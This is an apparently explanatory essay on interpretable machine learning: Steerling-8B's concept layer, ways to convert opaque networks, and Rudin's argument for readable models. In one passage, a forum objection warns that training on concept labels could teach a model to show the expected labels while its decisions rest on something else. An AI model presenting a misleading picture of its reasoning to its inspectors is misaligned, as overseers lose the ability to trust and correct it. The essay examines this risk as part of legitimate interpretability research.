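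CB-LLM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, uses named concepts alongside an unnamed side channel. To keep the concepts out of the side channel, they used adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained to detect the concepts there and the model is trained to make it fail. The classifier's failure suggests that the concepts are absent, although a stronger classifier might still detect them. Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define the concepts for each data set, such as sport and business for news articles. Guide Labs considers such lists far too narrow for training a general model, so it built a much larger list.

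### Labelling a trillion words by machine

The list is for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Guide Labs released in February 2026 and described in full in June. An automatic pipeline called Atlas produced its concepts in three stages:

- An open language model read 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents and gave each about 10 to 15 free-form tags. This produced 14 million different tags.
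- A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts.
- A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to new passages and then labelled the training text, about 11 billion passages.

The team also checked whether the names made sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in its passages. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing their source. On a scale of 1 to 5, the automatic names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for the names of similar but different concepts.

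The names are therefore good, but the labels on individual passages are weaker. A language model rated how strongly the assigned concepts were present in new passages, giving an average of 2.94 out of 5. A rating of 3 meant "moderately present", and a rating of 2 meant a minimal connection, which the team still counted as a success. In earlier stages, people's ratings were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's, so the true quality may be somewhat better.

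### How concepts add up to a word

Steerling is a masked diffusion model. In training, it sees text with some tokens hidden and learns to restore them, and it writes by filling in blocks of 64 tokens, several at a time. Its transformer produces a hidden state h for each position, as usual. A concept layer then splits h into three parts:

h = Σ k_i·K_i + Σ u_j·U_j + ε

The first sum covers the 33,732 known concepts, which have names. Each has a fixed vector K_i and an activation k_i between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h. The second sum covers 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder ε is whatever the two sums leave out. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts are active for any token.

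The logit of token y is the product of h with its stored vector W_y, so it splits into the same parts, with concept i contributing k_i·(K_i·W_y). Suppose the model has to complete "She went to the bank to ask about a …", and only three concepts are active.

| Part | Activation | Score for "loan" at full activation | Added to "loan" | Score for "river" at full activation | Added to "river" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
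| Known: personal finance | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Known: rivers and lakes | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Discovered, no name | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Remainder | – | – | 0.5 | – | 0.6 |
| Logit | | | 4.0 | | 1.0 |

The model gives "loan" about 20 times the probability of "river". If someone sets "personal finance" to zero and keeps everything else the same, the logits become 1.3 and 1.9, and "river" becomes more likely than "loan". A reader can calculate this change exactly from the table, without running the model again.

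For longer answers, the Guide Labs team adds up each concept's contributions over a passage. In its example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contributed most to part of the answer were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", but the fourth-largest contributor was "Small Number Representations".

### Training the three parts

Nothing in the formula makes a concept match its name, so this depends on training. One loss compares the activations with the Atlas labels, but each label applies to a whole passage, not to the specific words that express the concept. The loss therefore uses the probability that the concept is present somewhere in the passage, 1 − Π(1 − k_t), where k_t is the concept's activation at token t. With activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, this probability is 0.84, and it would be the same if the 0.8 were at another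 token. The loss therefore teaches the model which passages contain a concept, but not which tokens should activate it.

Other losses train the discovered concepts to represent what the labelled ones leave out, and penalise correlation between the two groups. Training also randomly sets parts of the remainder to zero so the model doesn't rely on it too heavily.

To limit leakage, the team replaced the predicted activations of known concepts with the values from the labels, at every step at first and at half of the steps later. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, phasing out the replacement completely during the main training run didn't affect how well the model predicted text, but its concepts matched their names less closely. On a scale of 1 to 5, a language model rated the match between each concept's name and the words its vector makes more likely at about 2.6, compared with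 3.7 when the replacement continued. Steerling itself scored 3.77. The team did phase out the replacement in a final, shorter stage of training, because no labels are available when people use the model.

### How much goes through the concepts?

The Guide Labs team measures the concepts' share of a logit by adding the absolute sizes of the known and discovered parts, then dividing by the sum of the absolute sizes of all three parts, including the remainder. In the example, the known concepts add 2.5 to the logit for "loan", the discovered concept adds 1.0 and the remainder adds 0.5, so the share is 87.5%. Steerling's average on new text was 87.6%.

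That figure combines known and discovered concepts, and the team doesn't report them separately. Three quarters of the concepts in the model have no label from Atlas, so the share that goes through named concepts could be much lower. The measure also ignores cancellation. If the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the discovered ones subtract 5, and the remainder adds 1, the concepts' share is 91%, even though they cancel out and the net change comes entirely from the remainder.

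The evidence on the remainder is mixed. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the team trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without a remainder, it predicted text worse throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was about 31% instead of 36%. The team therefore kept the remainder in Steerling.

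### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer worsens performance, the Guide Labs team trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. For each type, they fitted a power law to the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute.

| Model | Exponent | Fall in loss for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 12.9% |
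| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% |

They describe the effect of the concept layer as a "small, fixed" offset that doesn't grow with scale. But the offset is in the exponents, so the gap in loss isn't fixed, and in these experiments it narrows as compute grows. The team explains this by noting that every model has the same concept library, which accounts for 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling. This puts the smallest models at a particular disadvantage, and part of the narrowing comes from that disadvantage shrinking in larger models. The gap may not keep closing once the library is a negligible part of the model.

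The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's summary. The models without concepts used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and those with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰. The two ranges overlap only from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰, a factor of ten. Steerling used far more, 7.6 × 10²², but the team trained no matching 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer. Fits to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72. This shows that a concept model's loss stays predictable as the model grows, but not how much lower the loss would have been without concepts.

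Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The team compares it with six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, which used 2 to 16 times more compute. Those models averaged 57.8%, and the best of them, OLMo 2, averaged 67.3%.

Steerling beats two older models in the group, Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B, only because of a test of school mathematics. It scored 44.4% on that test, against their 13.1% and 17.4%, after a final phase of training that included a lot of mathematics. Without this test, both older models would be slightly ahead. Steerling also lost some general knowledge during training because the team hid too many tokens, a mistake unrelated to concepts that the final phase largely repaired. Because the models differ in so many other ways, the 10% gap is a poor measure of how much the concept layer reduces performance.

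### An exact sum on top of an opaque transformer

The sum in the concept layer is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever is missing, so it would be exact even if the concept vectors were random. Replacing the vector for "personal finance" with noise would change the remainder by the opposite amount and leave every logit the same.

In normal use, the concept layer has no effect on the output, because it splits h into three parts that add up to h again. Removing the layer after training would leave the text unchanged, as would removing a linear probe. Unlike a probe, the layer shaped the hidden states during training, when the model had to predict words with parts of the remainder missing and with labelled concepts in place of its own. This is a good reason to expect the concepts to be more than labels attached afterwards. But the evidence has to come from measurements such as the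 concepts' share and how well they match their names, since the parts add up to h exactly in either case.

The sum also doesn't explain why a concept was active. The layer reads the activations from h after all 32 transformer layers have run, when most of the computation that determines the next word is already done. In the bank example, the table would be the same whether "personal finance" was active because the model had inferred that the woman wants to borrow money or because it had already selected "loan", a word related to finance.

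The problem is worse when the possible answers share a topic, and most of the concepts in the library are topics. Suppose a concept called "arithmetic" is fully active whenever the model adds two numbers. Its vector is fixed, so it contributes the same amount to the score of "95" after 36 + 59 as after 36 + 58. The difference between a right and a wrong answer must therefore come from the discovered concepts, the remainder, or small variations in the activations that the names don't describe. The same problem could arise when a medical model chooses between "benign" and "malignant".

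For the layers below, the Guide Labs team uses integrated gradients, an analysis method that divides a logit among the words of the prompt. It moves each word's vector in small steps from a "hidden" marker to its actual value and adds up the effects on the logit. The team argues that this suits Steerling because training made the marker mean "no information here". This is true of the marker, but training never included the vectors in between, since every token was either hidden or visible. Integrated gradients also shares the Shapley value's difficulty with interactions, since both give each input of y = x1·x2 a share of 0.5.

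Steerling can also list training passages that resemble its answer, though the team says this shows similarity, not influence. They also say the design guarantees answers to specific questions about the output but doesn't explain every neuron or attention head. The fixed list of concepts has an advantage over sparse autoencoders because two training runs would use the same 33,732 names, whereas autoencoders often find different features when only the random seed changes. This advantage doesn't extend to Steerling's discovered concepts, which aren't tied to a fixed list.

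### A separate audit

Barbiero and colleagues tested how much the released model's predictions depend on its named concepts. They computed which small changes to the input would alter the final hidden state, then checked whether those changes would also alter the concepts. Their score is 0 if the concepts account for every such change and 1 if they account for none.

Keeping only the 500 or so most active named concepts lowered the score to below 0.1. The researchers conclude that predictions depend almost entirely on about 1.5% of the named concepts. By comparison, the written reasoning that Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, produces with its answers scored above 0.8. Since 500 concepts are still too many for a person to inspect, the researchers also tried keeping only 16. The remaining output then depended on exactly those 16, but the model's predictions got worse.

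This is useful evidence that a small part of the library accounts for most of the library's contribution to the prediction. It is weaker evidence about the whole prediction, because Barbiero and colleagues left the discovered concepts out of the calculation.

The score can also be low when the concepts are meaningless. Suppose a hidden state is two numbers, a and b. The readings a + b and a − b together determine both numbers, so any change that affects the output must also change at least one reading. The score would be 0 even if neither reading meant anything. Steerling's hidden state has 4,096 entries, so any 4,096 independent readings would pass the test. Far fewer would be enough if the state varies mainly in a few hundred directions. Running the same test with 500 arbitrary readings would show how much of the result is due to the concepts.

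### Do the labels have causal effects?

A forum comment on the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to any training on concept labels. The commenter calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model against the tool people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model learns to produce the right labels while its decisions depend on something else.

Guide Labs' main evidence against this is that people can steer the model with its concepts. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, added 100 concepts, one at a time, while Steerling continued 20 neutral prompts. A language model rated the resulting text. The average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

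The June report describes a similar test on 72 concepts, with both scores on a scale of 0 to 2. It also includes the simpler method of describing the concept in the prompt.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final training phase, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before the final phase, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
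| Before the final phase, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After the final phase, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. Before the final phase of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team added them. The team attributes this to the lack of such additions in earlier training. They then trained the model to respond, rewarding it for activating the added concept and for using words associated with it. Most of the effect came from elsewhere, though. In a shorter experiment, the concept score was 1.208 without this training and 1.244 with it.

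These results show that the concept vectors can change what the model writes, which rules out the strongest version of the objection. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the concepts when nobody is steering it. The team steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in the transformer's layers, and researchers can steer ordinary language models in much the same way with directions they find after training. A model can respond to such an addition even if its output normally depends on something else.

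Removing a concept would be a better test, but the method in the June report doesn't remove only what the concept contributed. Subtracting the vector for academic and commercial publishing made unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the vector had negative scores for them. The method therefore lowers only the logits of words that the vector favours, and also pushes the hidden states away from the concept. The amount subtracted from each logit doesn't depend on whether the concept was active, so this part of the method works much like a list of discouraged words.

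A more direct test would set a concept's own activation to zero on ordinary text, keep the remainder fixed, and check whether the predictions change as the concept's name suggests. The size of the change in each logit is known in advance, but the test is needed to see whether these changes fit the name.

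## Can a trained opaque network be turned into a transparent one?

Guide Labs trained Steerling from scratch, which is too expensive to repeat for every network already in use. Conversion instead starts from a trained network and produces something easier to read. The result may explain the old network or replace it, and the two uses need different evidence. A patient who wants to know why a hospital's model rated her as low risk last year needs an explanation that matches that model. If the hospital only wants a readable model for next year's patients, the new model can disagree with the old one as long as it is accurate.

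### Copying a network into a decision tree

Distillation trains a new model on an old model's answers. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, applied it to a network that recognises handwritten digits. At each branching point i, their tree multiplies the pixels x by a learned filter w_i and goes right with probability

p_i = σ(β·(x·w_i + b_i))

where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a larger β makes the choice more decisive. Each leaf at the bottom holds a fixed list of probabilities for the ten digits, and the tree answers with the list at the leaf it is most likely to reach. A tree of depth 8 has 255 filters, but any one answer depends on a path through only eight of them. A person can view each filter as a picture. One that separates 3s from 8s looks for ink in the two places where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open.

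The tree learned from a mixture of the correct labels and the network's probabilities, which contain more information than the labels. If the network gives a particular 3 a 20% chance of being an 8, the tree learns that this 3 looks somewhat like an 8. The method also worked on positions from the game Connect 4 and on measurements of printed letters.

| Data | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Original network |
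|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Printed letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

Distillation improved the tree every time, but on the digits the tree still made about four times as many errors as the network. Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to make the predictions itself, so it is a replacement for the network. They say it imitates the network's function but "works in a completely different way". If the tree were used to explain the network, it would get the network's output wrong for at least 2.45% of the digits, because their accuracies differ by that much. Even where the two agree, the tree's eight filters don't show how the network reached its answer.

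A copying method can also use the network's internals. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that extracts a decision tree this way, faster than the best known methods for learning one from data or queries. The algorithm assumes that the network's activations already represent the tree's intermediate steps, one for each path down from the root, in a simple linear form. A tree found under that assumption would correspond to something inside the network, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds.

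### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, argue that copying an ordinary network into a small tree is bound to oversimplify it, because its training never rewarded simplicity. Their remedy changes the network's training so that a small tree can follow it. An earlier paper by the same group, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, describes the method, which minimises

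error on the data + λ·Ω(W)

To calculate Ω(W), the program fits a decision tree to the network's yes-or-no predictions under its current weights W, then averages the number of decisions each case passes through. If 80% of patients need one decision and the rest need four, Ω is 1.6. A small change in the weights can leave the tree unchanged or restructure it, so Ω has no useful gradient. The team therefore trained a second small network to estimate Ω from W and used the gradient of that estimate.

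They tested recurrent networks on the records of 11,786 patients with sepsis and 53,236 with HIV. For sepsis, when the trees were limited to an average of 2 to 10 decisions, the penalty gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than standard penalties on large weights. But keeping the trees small still reduced accuracy. A network that predicted the need for mechanical ventilation with an AUC of 0.88 needed a tree with an average path of 60 decisions, far more than the 25 or so that the team considers possible to follow by hand. The 2019 paper eases this trade-off by fitting a separate tree to each of several groups that doctors already distinguish, such as surgical and non-surgical patients.

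Here the tree is an explanation, because the network still makes the predictions. The tree agreed with the network in 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the outcome. A doctor who used the tree to infer the network's predictions of death in hospital would get the prediction wrong for about one patient in five. High agreement can also be uninformative when an outcome is rare. If a network predicts death for 7% of patients, a tree that always predicts survival agrees with it 93% of the time.

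The trees did help a sepsis specialist judge the networks. He found it sensible that the tree predicting ventilation used measures of breathing. The tree predicting death assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure, which led to hypotheses about information missing from the records. Whether the network shares that fault has to be checked on the network itself.

### Adding a concept layer afterwards

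A less drastic conversion keeps most of the trained network. Engineers can freeze all of an image classifier except its last layer, so that each picture still produces the same feature vector h, and then replace that layer with two:

c = W_c·h, y = W_y·c

Each entry of c is meant to measure a named concept, and W_y shows how much each concept counts towards each class. Training W_c requires concept scores for many pictures. Label-free concept bottlenecks, such as those of Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), get them from a model such as CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase like "red wing". W_c is trained to reproduce these scores from h, and W_y is then trained to predict the class from them.

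The result replaces the old last layer. It could also explain that layer if the network's answers stayed the same, but this would not show that the concepts are named correctly. If there are at least as many independent concepts as entries in h, W_y can undo W_c and reproduce the old layer exactly, whatever the concepts measure. Whether the names are correct therefore depends on the model that supplied the scores.

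Barbiero and colleagues also gave Qwen2 and CLIP the red-digit test that Moondream2 had failed. Researchers commonly use all three models to supply concept scores. To test CLIP, the team compared its vector for each picture with its vector for the word "red". The three models disagreed with one another in most cases and often ordered the pictures incorrectly. Qwen2's answers, like Moondream2's, could change when the two pictures swapped places.

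A concept layer trained on such scores would also learn their errors, so its "red" score could be higher for the less red of two objects. The test covers only fine differences in shade for one concept, and deciding whether a bird has any red on it is easier. But concept layers usually pass on the exact score, so the order of the scores matters even when the concept sounds like a yes-or-no property.

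### Fine-tuning a language model into a B-cos network

Conversion can also change how every layer computes. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, started from BERT and two related models, which are older language models often used to classify text. They made three changes:

- They removed every constant (bias) that a layer adds to its result, because such constants belong to no word in the input.
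- They replaced the weighted sums with B-cos layers, which respond strongly only when input and weights point the same way. They kept the old weights as a starting point and set B to 1.5.
- They removed the non-linear function from the final classifier.

These changes disrupt what the model has learned, so the team then fine-tuned it on the classification task, both to recover what was lost and to learn the task in one run. As in other B-cos networks, the contributions of the inputs (here, words) add up exactly to the score for the predicted class. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of BERT, accuracy was about 1% lower on news topics and hate speech, and 4.21% lower on film reviews.

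To test the contributions, Wang and colleagues deleted the words ranked most important, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. A larger drop means the model relied more on the highly ranked words. The table compares the built-in contributions with the best of several analysis methods, such as LIME and Shapley values.

| Explanation | Model | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
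|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best analysis method | Ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Best analysis method | B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| Built-in contributions | B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

The built-in contributions did best on all three tasks, but comparing the top and bottom rows exaggerates their advantage. On film reviews, more than two thirds of the difference also appears when an analysis method is applied to the B-cos model, perhaps because deleting words affects that model more. Comparing explanations within B-cos BERT is fairer, and there the built-in contributions lead by 5 to 15 points.

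Deletion also creates unnatural texts, so the team added a test that joins passages from different classes and checks whether each class's credit goes to the right passage. The built-in contributions did better on two tasks, but on film reviews they scored 70.3, against 71.3 for Shapley values on ordinary BERT. The film review result is an exception to the paper's claim that the built-in contributions are "consistently" more faithful.

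B-cos BERT replaces an ordinary classifier, so its contributions describe only its own classification of a text. An ordinary classifier fine-tuned from the same BERT may rely on different words.

### Closing most of the attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, kept the original task and changed only the attention. Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so in an ordinary transformer a little information flows from every earlier token. The team added a gate A_ij between each pair of positions, which is open (1) with probability σ(q_i·k_j) and otherwise closed (0). Here q_i and k_j are the query and key that the attention head already computes. The head's output becomes

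[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)]·V

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Fine-tuning then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token loss CE at or below a target τ. It does this with the objective

(expected open gates) + λ·(CE − τ)

Fine-tuning adjusts λ as well as the network. λ falls when the loss is below the target, which gives priority to closing gates, and grows when the loss rises above the target, until predictions recover. Nobody has to choose the number of open gates in advance, and it can differ between heads and texts.

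| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. A loss 0.02 higher lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 2%, and a loss 0.04 higher lowers it by about 4%. These reductions are small, but the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the method does not sacrifice performance. Fine-tuning on a single graphics processor took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo, which is little compute compared with training a weight-sparse model from scratch.

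In GPT-2, each head now uses fewer than ten connections on average for a text of 64 tokens. When the model copies a sequence of letters, 9 heads are enough to account for 90% of its preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The drop in connections is less surprising, because the method directly removes almost all of them.

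Sparse attention also helps with attribution graphs, which show that one feature affects another but not which heads carry the effect. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small". In the original GPT-2, reaching 80% took more than forty heads. With only five heads to examine, the team could trace why they attended to "large". Features for "opposite" and "large" determined the heads' keys, and features for bracketed words determined the queries.

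These findings describe the sparse model, which computes differently from the original. When Draye and colleagues ranked heads by importance in the sparse and original versions of GPT-2, only 40–50% of the top heads were the same. Individual connections overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random. The team expected this because they aimed to reorganise the computation, not preserve it. A circuit found in the sparse version can therefore only suggest where to look in the original.

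### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI leave the old network unchanged. They trained a weight-sparse transformer alongside an existing dense one and linked the two with a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP. At point i, an encoder f_i maps the dense model's activations d_i to sparse-model activations, and a decoder g_i maps the sparse model's activations s_i back to dense-model activations. Each encoder-decoder pair works like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the activations the sparse model computes with.

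Training combines four losses. The first is the sparse model's ordinary next-token loss. The second compares activations directly, at every point:

NMSE(f_i(d_i), s_i) + NMSE(g_i(s_i), d_i)

NMSE is the squared error divided by the size of the target. A small error can still change the prediction greatly if it falls on the one feature that determines the answer, so the remaining two losses measure the effect on predictions. For the third, the dense model runs as far as point i, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the computation. The fourth starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. Both use the KL divergence to measure how far the final probabilities are from the dense model's own, with zero meaning they are identical. If the dense model gives a double quotation mark a probability of 90% and a single one 10%, but the mixed run gives 60% and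 40%, the divergence is about 0.23.

Each mixed run switches between the sparse and dense models only once, so training covers only a few of the possible combinations. A four-layer transformer has four attention and four MLP sublayers, each of which can be sparse or dense, giving 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Gao and colleagues call their losses a first-order approximation to training on all of them.

They then tested whether a change in the sparse model had the expected effect in the dense one. They picked a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes double from single quotation marks. They took the difference between its values for the two kinds of string, translated it through the bridge and added the result to the dense model's activations while the dense model was completing a double-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second sparse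 model, bridged to the same dense one, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines that should end in a colon, such as "while True", from lines that should not, such as "return True". This also shifted the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

The team chose both channels by hand, one in each sparse model, and tested them on a single small dense model. The results show that the bridges found directions that affect the dense model's answer, which a linear probe can also do, but not that the dense model computes the quotation type in the same steps as the sparse one. Because sparse models take so much compute, the team suggests training future bridges only on narrow, important behaviour in large models, such as deception or refusal.

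### Same answers, different steps

Two small networks show why matching outputs is not enough. Both compute x1·x2 for inputs of 0 or 1, but the first has a neuron a = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and outputs a, while the second has a neuron b = ReLU(x2 − x1) and outputs x2 − b.

| x1 | x2 | Output of both networks | First network with a = 0 | Second network with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
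| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two networks give the same output for every possible input, but neuron a in the first network detects that both inputs are on, while neuron b in the second detects that x2 is on and x1 is off. Switching the neurons off reveals this difference. Using the first network to explain the second would therefore give a wrong account of b, the second network's only neuron.

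A model that replaces the old network only has to pass such tests itself, as B-cos BERT did when the team deleted words. A model meant to explain the old network also has to predict how that network responds to interventions. A decision tree has no parts that correspond to neurons, so researchers can only intervene on the inputs. For example, they can change one of a patient's measurements and check whether the tree and the network respond alike. The agreement of 81% to 93% was measured only on unaltered records.

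With an added concept layer, the old and new classifiers share the vector h, so researchers can shift h along a concept's direction and compare how their outputs change. They can edit the picture to test separately whether the concept's name is accurate. For sparse attention, they can copy the same head's activations from a corrupted prompt into both versions of the model and compare the effects.

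Bridges allow the most detailed comparison, because they translate at every layer. Researchers could change an early node of the sparse circuit, make the translated change in the dense model, run both for a few layers and compare their activations. If the dense model computed the same answer in a different way, the intermediate activations would differ. Gao and colleagues think that full confidence even in their sparse circuits requires causal scrubbing. This test replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Running it through the bridges would show whether an explanation of the sparse model is also true of the dense one.

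## How much performance does transparency cost, and what does it buy?

A hospital that wants a transparent model may have to accept lower accuracy. It may also need more computing time, labeled data or experts' time. These sacrifices can partly substitute for one another. For example, a weight-sparse transformer can predict text as well as a dense one if it uses far more computation, but it predicts less well with the same amount.

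### Computation, labels and expert time

Readable models can be slow to train even when they are small. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) timed such models on tabular data (rows of cases with named columns). Flexible ones, such as additive models with learned curves, needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as the simplest. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as the standard method, which chooses one split at a time without revising earlier ones, but it produced much smaller trees that were almost as accurate. Final training runs were limited to five minutes on a single processor core, so few users would notice the extra time.

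Getting labels can be a bigger obstacle. The bird photographs used for the concept bottleneck model came with about 1.3 million attribute labels. Guide Labs used models to generate labels instead of labelling by hand, but the labels were imperfect.

The cost of expert time is harder to put a number on. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mentions a medical collaborator who spent months trying to build a short scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the points. Software can now do much of this by minimising

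(share of training cases misclassified) + λ·(size of the model)

If size is measured by the number of rules, λ is the accuracy a designer will give up to remove one rule. With λ = 0.01, another rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1 case in 100. Finding the best model is computationally hard in the worst case, but a program called CORELS solved one real problem of this kind in under a minute. People still have to choose meaningful inputs and decide what counts as readable in their field.

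### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks these costs are usually worth paying when a model's mistakes can cost people their health or freedom. Her argument has four premises:

- An explanation added to an opaque model is wrong for some inputs, and users can't tell which.
- For many data sets, a large number of different models are about equally accurate.
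- If those models differ enough in their predictions, at least one of them is probably readable.
- In high-stakes decisions, searching for that model costs less than using a flawed one.

She concludes that organisations should look for an accurate readable model before they try to explain an opaque one.

Rudin's example of a misleading explanation concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores. Because their model depended on race, they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce scores calculated without it. Her objection is a good reason to distrust copies of a model, but it doesn't apply to analysis that intervenes on the original.

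The set of nearly equally accurate models is called the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a tolerance ε, it is

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

Rudin expects the set to be large because data are finite. If a model is right in 80% of 1,000 test cases, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from a model that is right 81% of the time. With a million cases, the standard error is only 0.04 points. Limited data therefore leaves many more models to choose from when they are trained on a hospital's records than when they are trained on the amount of text used for a language model, although a user can always accept a larger ε.

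*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a more formal reason to expect the set to contain a readable model. Suppose the set contains a complicated function, such as a high-degree polynomial, and every function within a distance r of it. Then any simple function within r of the complicated one is also in the set and is about as accurate.

For some tasks, no simple function is that close. One example is a lamp that is on when an odd number of ten switches are up. All perfectly accurate models of it compute the same function. A model that adds one term per switch does no better than guessing, and a decision tree needs 1,024 leaves, because flipping any switch changes the answer. Yet the rule can be stated in one sentence. Whether a designer finds a readable model therefore also depends on which forms of model they search.

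*Interpretable Machine Learning* also gives a rule of thumb that the Rashomon set is probably large if very different methods, such as logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks, perform about equally well on a data set. In the lamp example, logistic regression would fail even if a network succeeded, and that gap would correctly warn that the set may not be large.

### How strong are Rudin's examples?

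COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, and a list of rules found by CORELS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

However, COMPAS was designed by experts and is not an opaque neural network. Rudin believes it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a short public model can replace a long secret one, but not that it can match the best learned model. For the latter claim, she relies on separate studies in which readable methods predicted re-arrest about as well as standard ones.

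Rudin's credit-scoring example is more relevant. In 2018, the company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Her team instead entered a readable additive model and won a prize. She reports that readable and opaque models performed equally well on that data.

Transparency can raise accuracy by helping people improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the models revealed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the records were produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and in the end the most accurate models were sparse and had meaningful inputs.

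A short model also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes because it needs few inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries contains at least one error 73% of the time, compared with 3% for a form with three. An opaque model with three inputs would have the same benefit, though.

### Objections and replies

The most important objection is that nearly all this evidence comes from tabular data. People have already chosen and named the columns, so much of the work a network does on a photograph is finished before training starts. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, but replies that readability must mean something different there. She says that ProtoPNet, the network that compares birds with stored image patches, is about as accurate as the networks it was built from. But only its final comparison is readable, so ProtoPNet is weak evidence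 that a fully readable image classifier exists.

Madsen and colleagues, who called for a new paradigm in 2024, object that most companies lack the expertise to build their own transparent models, so they choose between basic ones, such as decision trees, and opaque networks trained by others. Because most research pursues accuracy alone, designers of transparent models are also always catching up. Rudin answers that in high-stakes uses, analysts' time costs less than a bad model. That argument works for a court system or a large hospital, but less well for a small clinic that buys its software.

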